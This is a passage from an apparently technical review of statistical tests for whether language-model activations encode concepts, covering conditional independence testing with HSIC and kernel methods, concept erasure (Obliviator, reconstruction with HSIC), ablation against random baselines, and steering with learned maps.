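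Each latent affected several concepts by itself. Changing two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98, so the latents did not interfere with each other. Some of the effect on several concepts may come from the measurement, because an activation five times above its normal maximum can take the final layer into a range where the probes are unreliable. Still, the result shows that a latent's statistical relation to a single concept, in clean data with known labels, is poor evidence that changing the latent will affect only that concept.

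### Balanced data and shuffling within groups

The simplest remedy is to balance the data so that the concept is equally common for every value of the confound. For HSIC with a fixed kernel, only the dataset under test needs balancing. With the proportions above, a set of 1,000 film reviews contains 400 positive and 100 negative documentary reviews, and 100 positive and 400 negative horror reviews. Keeping 100 reviews of each of these four kinds makes topic and sentiment independent and reduces the topic neuron's HSIC to zero, but it discards 600 reviews. Ten yes-or-no confounds have 1,024 combinations, each of which would need positive and negative examples, so full balance is rarely possible for more than a few confounds.

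Shuffling within groups keeps all the data. The researcher shuffles the sentiment labels only among reviews of the same topic and uses the sum of the HSIC scores within the topics as the test statistic. Every shuffle preserves the relation between topic and both sentiment and activation. For the topic neuron, all shuffles give the same score as the real labels, so the p-value is 1. A neuron that distinguishes positive from negative documentaries would still score higher with the real labels.

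The test loses power when the confound nearly determines the concept. If only one of 50 documentary reviews is negative, there are just 50 ways to arrange the labels in that group.

Continuous confounds such as text length have to be divided into bins, and some of the confounding survives inside each bin. Suppose length runs evenly from 0 to 1, and a neuron's activation and the probability that the concept is present both equal the length. Without any adjustment, about a dozen inputs give an even chance of detecting the spurious relation. With ten equal bins, a test that adds up the covariances within the bins needs about 770 for the same chance. With 6,920 inputs, it would almost always detect a dependence, even though the neuron encodes only length. Narrower bins reduce the problem but leave fewer inputs in each.

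### Why no test works for every continuous confound

Better binning can't remove this difficulty completely. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that it affects every possible test. If a test of whether *A* and *Y* are independent given a continuous confound *Z* has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which they are, then its probability of detecting any real conditional dependence is also at most 5%, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

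Conditional independence is hard to test when the confound *Z* is continuous, because *Z* can carry unlimited information in its distant decimal places. For any dataset in which *A* and *Y* are dependent given *Z*, a nearly identical dataset could record the value of *A* in the far decimals of *Z*. Knowing *Z* exactly would then determine *A*, so *A* and *Y* would be independent given *Z*. No test on a finite sample can distinguish the two cases. The theorem also covers yes-or-no concepts, but it requires the confound to be continuous. If the confound has only a few values, testing within each value is valid and powerful. Tests of ordinary independence don't have the problem either, because shuffling always controls their false alarms.

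Text length is very unlikely to encode an activation in its fifteenth decimal place, but the theorem still means that a useful test must assume something about how the confound acts, typically that its effects are smooth, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easy to judge. The researcher regresses *A* on *Z* and *Y* on *Z* with any method, then tests whether the two sets of residuals have zero covariance. The false-alarm rate is correct in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/*n*. But like a linear probe, the test misses two-sided codes.

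Applying HSIC to the residuals can produce false alarms, because regression removes the confound's effect on the average but not its effect on the spread. In an example from Shah and Peters, *A* is *Z* times one random number and *Y* is *Z* times another, independent one. Given *Z*, *A* and *Y* are independent. The best prediction of either from *Z* is zero, so the residuals are *A* and *Y* themselves. Both tend to be large in magnitude when *Z* is, and a powerful HSIC test will therefore detect a dependence between them.

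### Kernel tests that adjust for confounds

The kernel conditional-independence test (KCIT) addresses this weakness by mapping the activations, the concept and the confound to kernel features. It then predicts the first two sets of features from the third and measures the correlation between the residuals. Since the features include squares and other nonlinear functions, the regression can also remove the confound's effects on the spread of the activations and the concept. RCoT is a faster version that replaces the infinitely many features with a small random set. Both compute p-values using a large-sample approximation. Shah and Peters note that KCIT's false-alarm rate approaches the intended level for each distribution separately, but no single sample size is enough for all distributions.

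These tests were not designed for images or wide layers. In *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a trained network to convert each image to a shorter vector, then apply a conditional test to the vectors. They prove that the conversion adds no false positives if the network was trained on other data, or on only the images and confounds of the dataset being tested, without its concept labels. The activations of a frozen language model meet this condition as long as its training didn't include those labels.

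Simnacher and colleagues compared five tests on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They simulated a trait from the scans and real confounds such as age, sex and head size, then ran each test 200 times per setting, with samples of 145 to 10,000 people.

| Test | How it adjusts for confounds | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald test | Linear regression | Too many above 1,475 people if confounding is nonlinear | High |
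| RCoT | Regression on random kernel features | Too many up to 1,100 people | High |
| Nearest neighbours | Swaps labels between people with similar confounds | Controlled | High only if the image vectors suit the trait |
| Prediction (FCIT) | Compares predictions with and without the image | Controlled | Low |
| Conditional permutation | Shuffles labels according to their estimated probability given the confounds | Some excess at medium sample sizes | Low with several confounds |

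The linear Wald test got worse as the sample grew, because more data made the remaining confounding easier to detect. RCoT improved with sample size, but it still produced slightly too many false alarms at about 2,000 and 5,000 people when there were more than two confounds. The nearest-neighbour test was the better choice for small samples, but it took 37 minutes per run with 1,100 people, which would be too slow for a search over thousands of neurons.

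Conditional permutation did poorly here, but it could be useful for language models because the researcher has to estimate only how likely the label is given the confounds, for example how likely a review is to be positive given its topic and length. Simnacher and colleagues show that the excess of false alarms is at most the total error of this estimate over the whole dataset, however complicated the activations are. The low power came from the statistic they combined it with, a kernel-based partial correlation that relies on nearest neighbours. HSIC could replace this statistic, though their simulations did not include that combination.

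### Testing predictions instead of layers

An audit can also test whether a network's predictions depend on a concept. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), by Teneggi and Sulam, does this with an HSIC-based independence test that examines the inputs one at a time. The method comes from *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022), which describes such a test as a series of bets.

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each round takes two new inputs and uses a scoring function learned from earlier rounds to compare their real concept-prediction pairs with the pairs formed by swapping the two predictions. The bettor stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on the real pairs scoring higher. If concept and prediction are independent, the swap makes no difference on average, so the bets are fair and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The test can therefore declare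 a dependence at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose each bet pays even money and the bettor wins 75% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.13 per round on average, so the wealth takes about 23 rounds, or 46 inputs, to reach 20. With λ = 0.9, the wealth shrinks towards zero even though the dependence is real. Practical versions adjust λ as they go.

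Unlike with a permutation test, the researcher can look at the result after every input and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. The scoring function can also improve during the test without a separate training set, because each bet is fixed before its data arrive. But the test of global importance still tests only ordinary independence. If a sentiment classifier used only the topic of a review, the test would eventually flag any concept related to the topic as important.

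Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed testing whether a classifier uses a property by checking whether its predictions are related to that property among inputs with the same true label. They hold the label fixed because a classifier's predictions will be related to every property that differs between the classes, whether or not the classifier uses it. If the relation remains with the label fixed, the label can't explain it. They argue that the network must then be using the property, because their causal model contains no other common cause.

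Their demonstration uses a network with a single filter, small enough that the right answer is known, to distinguish images of a box from images of a cross. Seven small patterns occur only in boxes, and each explains more than 97% of the variance in the network's output. When the true class is held fixed, only the pattern that matches the filter is still significantly related to the output. The p-values for the other six range from 0.38 to 0.98.

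In real images, properties are related to each other even within a class. Similarly, if a sentiment classifier uses a review's topic, and topic is related to mentions of archive footage, its predictions will also be related to those mentions, even among positive reviews. The test would then indicate that the classifier uses mentions of archive footage. A later paper by the same group acknowledges that meaningful features overlap, so a researcher has to decide what information each tested feature should include.

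*Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) applied three conditional dependence tests to skin-lesion classifiers. The classifiers appeared to use a lesion's asymmetry and border, which dermatologists also use, but not its colour. They also appeared to use the patient's age and skin colour, and the coloured patches that appear in some images of harmless moles.

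Before this, the researchers tested four features that should be irrelevant, including the lesion's orientation in the photograph and the image's ID number. Across 92 combinations of feature and classifier output, they found one dependence with partial correlation, four with a test based on decision trees, and twelve with HSIC. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about one.

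Some of HSIC's detections may be real. All three tests linked the image ID to one classifier's melanoma score, and ID numbers may reflect where an image came from. But some detections may be errors caused by the adjustment for the true label. The researchers subtracted each class's average from the feature and from the prediction, then computed HSIC on the remainders and shuffled them across all classes. This leaves differences in spread between classes, as in Shah and Peters' example. If both the feature and the prediction vary more among melanomas than among harmless lesions, HSIC can detect a relation even when the two are unrelated within each class. The kernel was unusually wide, which should have made HSIC less sensitive to spread, so differences in spread may not explain all twelve detections. Shuffling within each class would have avoided the problem, and was feasible because the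 true label has only a few values.

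## Experiments that erase, ablate or steer

Measuring activations can't show whether a network uses a concept, so researchers also change the activations. They erase a concept and check whether any detector still finds it, ablate (switch off) related components and watch the output, or steer the model by giving the concept a different value. Erasure mainly tests the detectors, while ablation and steering test whether the detected features matter to the model's behaviour.

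### What a nonlinear detector finds after linear erasure

LEACE, the linear erasure method of Belrose and colleagues, makes the average activation the same with and without the concept. Linear probes then can't beat a constant guess, so a detector that still finds the concept must be using more than averages. This test is more sensitive than comparing a linear and a nonlinear probe on the original activations, where a nonlinear probe can barely improve on a linear one that is already right 99% of the time.

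Suppose a layer has two neurons. One outputs 1 for emotional sentences and 0 for neutral ones, and the other is the two-sided neuron from the four-sentence example. Linear erasure makes the first neuron constant but does not change the second, because its covariance with the label is already zero. Gaussian HSIC between the erased activations and the label is 0.022, the same as for the two-sided neuron by itself.

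However, a nonlinear detector can also succeed after linear erasure when the original code was linear. In the feature-selection counterexample, the strong and weak neurons output +1 or −1 and match a balanced label 90% and 80% of the time, so their covariances with the label are 0.8 and 0.6. Up to scaling, the only weighted sum of the two that has zero covariance with the label is 0.6 × strong − 0.8 × weak. Linear erasure keeps only this sum.

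| Strong neuron | Weak neuron | Remaining sum | Share of inputs labelled +1 | Share of inputs labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.2 | 72% | 2% |
| +1 | −1 | 1.4 | 18% | 8% |
| −1 | +1 | −1.4 | 8% | 18% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 2% | 72% |

The remaining sum averages zero for both labels, so a linear probe cannot use it to predict the label. But the four combinations still have four different values. A detector that picks the more likely label for each value is right 90% of the time, as before the erasure, and the sum still carries all 0.64 bits of information about the label. The erasure only makes this information harder to detect, with the squared MMD at σ = 1 falling from 0.98 to about 0.04.

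In this example, the erasure itself turned a linear code into a nonlinear one. Finding a concept after linear erasure therefore shows that the erasure was incomplete, but not that the network had stored the concept nonlinearly. Linear erasure would remove the concept completely if the activations in both classes were normally distributed with the same covariance, but there is no reason to expect a neural network's activations to be distributed this way.

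Mapping the activations to kernel features and applying linear erasure there isn't a sufficient remedy, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. It stops predictors that are linear in those features, but a detector that applies another nonlinear function to the features may still recover the concept, as in the table.

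### Erasing with HSIC

Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues propose, trains a network to produce a new representation *Z* and computes HSIC on *Z* itself. In its simplest form it minimises

HSIC(*Z*, *C*) − HSIC(*Z*, *T*),

where *C* is the concept to erase and *T* is a task that *Z* should still support. The first term pushes *Z* towards independence from the concept, and the second rewards dependence on the task. Obliviator also rewards dependence on the original activations, so it can run without task labels.

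The two goals compete, and training on them in one go worked badly. With a single network, accuracy on both the concept and the task fell at first, then oscillated without the concept ever reaching chance. Obliviator therefore works in rounds:

1. Train a small network to minimise the HSIC objective.
2. Consider kernel functions of its output that have zero covariance with the concept. Among these, find the ones with the largest covariances with the original activations, the round's input and, if available, the task labels.
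3. Use the values of those functions as the input to the next round.

The second step is linear erasure in kernel space, which isn't sufficient alone but gives the next network an easier starting point.

Simai and colleagues keep only the first HSIC term. An encoder turns the activations *X* into a code *Z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *X* from *Z* and the concept label together. Training minimises

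‖*X* − decoder(*Z*, *C*)‖² + λ HSIC(*Z*, *C*).

Since the decoder receives the concept label separately, *Z* doesn't need to contain it. A short calculation shows why reconstruction is the right way to preserve everything else. *Z* is a function of *X*, so I(*X*; *Z*) equals the information that *X* and *C* jointly carry about *Z*. The chain rule splits this into I(*C*; *Z*), which is zero under independence, and I(*X*; *Z* | *C*). Hence

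I(*X*; *Z*) = H(*X* | *C*) − H(*X* | *Z*, *C*),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. The data fix the first term. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, so no other code independent of the concept can retain more information about *X*.

The encoder could lower a Gaussian HSIC simply by shrinking its output. In the earlier example, dividing the activations by ten reduced HSIC almost to zero. Simai and colleagues prevent this by scaling every code to length 1 before computing HSIC. Akbari and colleagues also normalise each sample, but they do so to stop the network from raising HSIC artificially by rescaling its output.

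### What erasure costs

Both groups tested their methods on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to predict the profession after erasing gender. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time. The table gives approximate results from Simai and colleagues, who ran both methods on frozen activations.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, untouched | After reconstruction and HSIC | After Obliviator |
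|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 81% | 74% | 56–61% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 57% | 85% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 63% | 83% | 81% | 66–74% |

The ranges cover Obliviator with and without profession labels. Simai and colleagues never use these labels for erasure. For each method they reported the best of five training runs, so all the results are slightly optimistic. Akbari and colleagues describe the loss for DeepSeek as mild when Obliviator has the profession labels, but in the later comparison even the better variant lost about 15 points.

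Some loss of task accuracy is unavoidable when the task and the concept are correlated. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation in happy and sad tweets written in African-American or Standard American English, using dialect as a proxy for race. They erased dialect from the activations of DeepMoji, a model trained on emojis. When the dialects were balanced, erasing dialect until it could be predicted with only 55% accuracy reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

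No method could have kept all of it on data with that skew. If the two sentiments are equally common, 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same share *q* of both groups happy. Its error rate is therefore at least |0.8 − *q*| in one group and |0.2 − *q*| in the other. These average at least 0.3, so sentiment accuracy can't exceed 70%.

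The theory behind the reconstruction method avoids this conflict by assuming that the concept is independent of everything else in the activations. Simai and colleagues tested the assumption in a simulation with three hidden numbers and a four-valued concept that depended increasingly on one of them. As the dependence grew, a nonlinear probe still predicted the concept no better than chance. The code gradually lost information about the number the concept depended on, but kept almost all the information about the other two.

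### A probe at chance does not prove erasure

When Akbari and colleagues trained a single large network to erase gender, small neural-network probes on its output predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel was still right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the dimension of the output with Obliviator's second step, the neural-network probes also reached about 80%. The original output therefore still contained information about gender that the probes had failed to learn.

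Both groups therefore report the best of several probes. In the later study, three other kinds of probe predicted gender from the erased biographies with 54.3 to 56.8% accuracy, close to the 53.7% baseline. The weakest result was on DIAL-MENTION, where the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user and the concept is again dialect. With balanced classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier still identified the dialect 57.3% of the time.

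Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly, with Gaussian HSIC on held-out data. They drew 20 subsamples that shared no tweets and ran on each a permutation test with 500 shuffles at the 5% level. The table shows how many subsamples the test rejected independence for.

| Dataset | Activations | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | Frozen BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
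| | Erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Frozen BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| | Erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |

At 1,000 tweets, the erased codes look independent of dialect. At 5,000, more than half of the tests on DIAL-MENTION detect a dependence, because the test has more power, not because the codes have changed. Even the four rejections at 2,000 tweets are evidence of a dependence, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would falsely produce four or more rejections in 20 tests less than 2% of the time.

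The twenty non-rejections at 1,000 tweets are weak evidence of independence, because each test had very little chance of detecting the remaining dependence. Fitting the power formula from Xu and colleagues to the two larger sample sizes gives a 50% chance of detection at about 3,700 tweets for DIAL-MENTION and 5,000 for DIAL-SENTIMENT. At 1,000 tweets, the fitted power is about 3% for DIAL-MENTION and 6% for DIAL-SENTIMENT, close to the 5% false-alarm rate. These estimates are rough because each size has only 20 subsamples. A single test on all 100,000 tweets in the 20 largest subsamples would almost certainly reject independence.

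The erasure still removed most of the dependence, reducing HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. Simai and colleagues calculated these factors conservatively, dividing the lower end of the confidence interval for frozen BERT by the upper end for the erased codes. An upper limit on the remaining HSIC is more useful than a non-significant test because it shows how much dependence could remain, but it doesn't translate directly into a limit on a probe's accuracy.

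To claim that a layer lacks a concept, a researcher has to say how strong a dependence must be for the test to detect it.

### Components that affect the probe but not the output

These erasure experiments change a copy of the activations that is not fed back into the language model. To find out whether a detected feature affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change it inside the model as it runs.

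In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what part of a layer computes instead of its activations. Researchers can use transcoders to trace which latents contributed to a chosen number, usually the model's score for the next token, and draw them as a graph. Palit and colleagues drew a second graph for a linear probe's score.

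They then removed either the latents that appeared in only one of the graphs or those that appeared in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose predicted next token changed.

| Latents removed | Gemma, toxicity | Gemma, truthfulness | Llama, toxicity | Llama, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
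| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 (100%) | 41.8 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.5 (38%) | 2.9 (67%) | 0.67 (78%) | 0.08 (17%) |

For toxicity, in both models, removing the latents tied only to the probe greatly lowered the probe score and never changed the next token. Removing those tied only to the next token always changed that token and hardly affected the probe. Both exceptions to this pattern were for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe's latents changed the next token in a quarter of the prompts. In Llama, removing them didn't change the probe score, perhaps because the probe was on the second layer and had a very low score to begin with.

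Palit and colleagues conclude that the models represent a concept and produce output through separate mechanisms. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the researchers chose the first group of latents for being absent from the next token's graph. If the graphs are accurate, removing these latents should have little effect on the next token. Removing the shared latents is a better test of whether the concept and the output are connected. In Gemma, this lowered the probe score even further and often also changed the next token.

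Measuring only the next token can also miss effects on later text. A model that has just read a toxic comment quoted in a report might predict "removed" whether or not it represents toxicity, but that representation could affect a later sentence. Still, the toxicity results show that a component can contribute strongly to a detector's score and have no visible effect on the output. Like the detector's score, a high HSIC score would be poor evidence that the model uses such a component in that context.

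The probes also relied on latents with little connection to the concept. For sentiment, the most informative latent appeared in the probe's graph for 87 of 100 prompts. It was about equally active for positive and negative prompts, so it probably responded to the kind of text rather than its sentiment. One of the most informative latents for truthfulness responded to place names, which are common in the dataset's false statements.

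### Ablation with a random baseline

Switching off enough neurons will damage any model, so an ablation needs a comparison with other neurons. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) includes this comparison in a study of how code models represent Python constructs such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that use it and control prompts that contain the same keyword in a string, comment or variable name. The candidate neurons were strongly active on every prompt with the construct but not on every control prompt.

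Wilam set these neurons to zero in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and measured the change in the log-probability of the target token. The table shows the change for prompts with the construct minus the change for the controls, and the same difference for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Negative numbers mean that the damage was specific to the construct.

| Construct | Neurons | Effect of chosen neurons | Effect of random neurons |
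|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| Try | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| While | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| Assert | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| For | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| Break | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as passes, the next two as marginal and "break" as a failure. Without the random baseline, "break" would have looked as successful as "assert".

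Even the successful cases are weak. An effect of −0.054 corresponds to a reduction in probability of about 5%. The random sets' effects range from −0.066 to +0.066, so chance alone can produce differences as large as those in the successful cases. Wilam also reports each construct at the layer where ablation had its largest effect, which favours the chosen neurons. A stronger test would select the layer in the same way for many random sets.

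Linear probes on the same model separated the constructs from their controls with 97.6 to 99.7% accuracy at every layer. This included constructs with fewer than about 20 candidate neurons, for which ablation had no measurable effect, so probe accuracy couldn't be used to predict which ablations would have an effect. The probes may have used activity below Wilam's threshold, or just the difference between code and a comment.

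### Turning a dependence score into an intervention

An HSIC score does not give a direction for changing activations, so a researcher who wants to change them also needs a gradient, a subspace or a learned map.

The gradient comes from the function *f* behind the score, which compares an activation's average similarity to inputs with and without the concept. Moving the activation uphill on *f* should make it look more like an input with the concept. In the four-sentence example, where the emotional sentences are at −1 and 1, *f* has its minimum at 0. A neutral sentence at exactly 0 has a gradient of zero and doesn't move. One at 0.1 moves up and one at −0.1 moves down, each towards the nearer emotional sentence, but they don't stop there. *f* peaks near 1.9, because moving past 1 reduces the similarity to neutral sentences faster than the similarity to emotional ones. Maximising *f* would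 therefore push the activation to a value that no real sentence produces.

A subspace is safer for removing a concept. Setting the two-sided neuron to 0 makes every sentence neutral, even though the code is nonlinear. For a whole layer, the matrix *M* that recursive feature machines learn can provide this subspace. However, erasing a subspace may also remove other concepts. In the BlueDot puzzle network, "food" and "country" share an axis. In the simplified version, food is present at 1 and 3, and country at −1 and 1, so setting the axis to 0 would erase both. Turning "country" off without affecting "food" would require moving 1 to 3 and −1 to −3. Adding a fixed vector can't do this because the two shifts are in opposite directions.

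The decoder in the reconstruction method is a learned map that can make such moves, because it can rebuild the activations with a different concept label. Simai and colleagues used it to convert female biographies to male ones, then applied a gender classifier trained on the original activations. On BERT, the classifier labeled 99.9% of the converted activations male. Shifting the original female activations by the difference between the class means did equally well, with almost the same profession accuracy. By this measure, a nonlinear map adds little for a concept that is so easy to change linearly.

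The two methods differ more in how much of the original gender remains. On Llama-2-7B, newly trained probes could identify it from untouched activations 78% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 63% after the decoder's conversion but rose to 94% after the shift in means, probably because the shift depends on the original label. Even an activation with no trace of gender moves one way if the biography is about a man and the other way if it is about a woman, so the shift itself reveals the gender. A classifier trained before the edit can therefore be fooled even when the edit has made the activations more dependent on gender.

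The same researchers also tried to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. Replacing each activation with the decoder's output ruined the text: perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Reconstruction without steering did similar damage, so the decoder's small errors were to blame. Simai and colleagues instead kept the original activation *h* and added only the difference between two reconstructions:

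*h*′ = *h* + β [decoder(*z*, non-toxic) − decoder(*z*, toxic)],

where *z* is the code for *h* and β sets the strength.

They compared methods at steering strengths that kept the text about equally close to the prompt's topic. Under the mildest steering, average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with the decoder and to 0.076 with a fixed vector, with perplexities of 3.8 and 4.0. Under the strongest, the decoder and an affine map that matches the means and covariances of the classes both reduced toxicity to 0.018, but perplexity was 6.9 with the decoder and 7.7 with the affine map. The decoder's advantage is thus small and mostly in fluency.

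Simai and colleagues made all of these changes just before the model's output step, because later layers can partly undo an earlier change by drawing on unmodified tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the map can control the output, but not that a nonlinear feature in a middle layer normally controls it.

### Does a probe gap predict failed steering?

Steering with a fixed vector can fail when a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, as happens with the two-sided code. Adding 1 to the neuron makes neutral sentences emotional, but it also moves the emotional sentences at −1 to 0, making them neutral. No fixed vector can turn all the emotional sentences neutral.

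The prediction is less reliable in general, because the two probes measure what information a detector can extract, while steering depends on what later layers respond to. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment on birth years, the linear probe with the lowest prediction error gave a direction with no effect on the output. A nonlinear probe could not have revealed this by finding a better code, because the linear probe's direction simply didn't affect the model's output. Conversely, steering can still work despite a gap between the probes if the researcher changes only inputs that lack the concept, as when 1 is added only to neutral sentences in the two-sided example.

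A study of this question also has to separate the effect of the gap from that of the linear probe's accuracy. The gap can be large only when the linear probe does badly, and a poor linear direction is likely to steer badly whatever a nonlinear probe finds. The gap is a useful predictor only if it predicts how well steering works among concepts with equally accurate linear probes. The study also has to steer at the same layer and with comparable strengths, or the result may reflect those choices instead.

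### Maps that can make any explanation work

Learned nonlinear maps can make a false explanation of a network look correct, even though they seem to solve the problem of steering nonlinear codes. For example, a researcher might claim that a layer represents negative words and negation separately and that the network then combines them. To test this, the researcher can use a learned map to convert the layer's activation into two coordinates, one for each feature. They then replace the negation coordinate with its value from another sentence, map the result back to an activation and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

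Suppose the network has only memorised the sentiment of the four sentences in the negation example and computes nothing about negation. As long as their activations differ, a sufficiently flexible map can assign them the coordinates (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Changing the negation coordinate of "The film was bad" from 0 to 1 moves it from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which the map turns back into the activation for "The film was not bad". The network then outputs "positive", as predicted. Every other swap also works. The test succeeds because the map contains the structure the researcher was looking for in the network.

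A linear map would produce the right activation only if the four activations formed a parallelogram, so that adding "not" shifted the activation by the same vector in both sentences. A network could memorise the sentences without arranging their activations this way, so a linear map's success is evidence that the network did more than memorise them.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves a general version of this problem. Under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps made randomly initialised language models pass the swap test perfectly on a task they couldn't do. An untrained network can pass because the map can return any activation that produces the desired output, even if no real sentence would produce that activation.

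Requiring linear maps avoids this problem but rules out codes like the one for "country". A researcher who allows nonlinear maps can limit their flexibility in advance, test them on feature combinations left out of their training data, and run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the procedure works equally well on the untrained copy, its success isn't evidence of what the network learned.

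This objection applies less to the decoder that Simai and colleagues trained, because it learned only to reconstruct activations from a code and a label. Its training never used the language model's output, so training couldn't favor activations that produced the desired text. Its success in reducing toxicity is therefore better evidence of an effect on the output than success on a swap test whose map was trained to pass. However, the result reflects the decoder's whole change to the activation, which may include anything that differed between toxic and non-toxic prompts in the training data. One such difference is topic, which alone predicts a prompt's toxicity label 71% of the time in that dataset.
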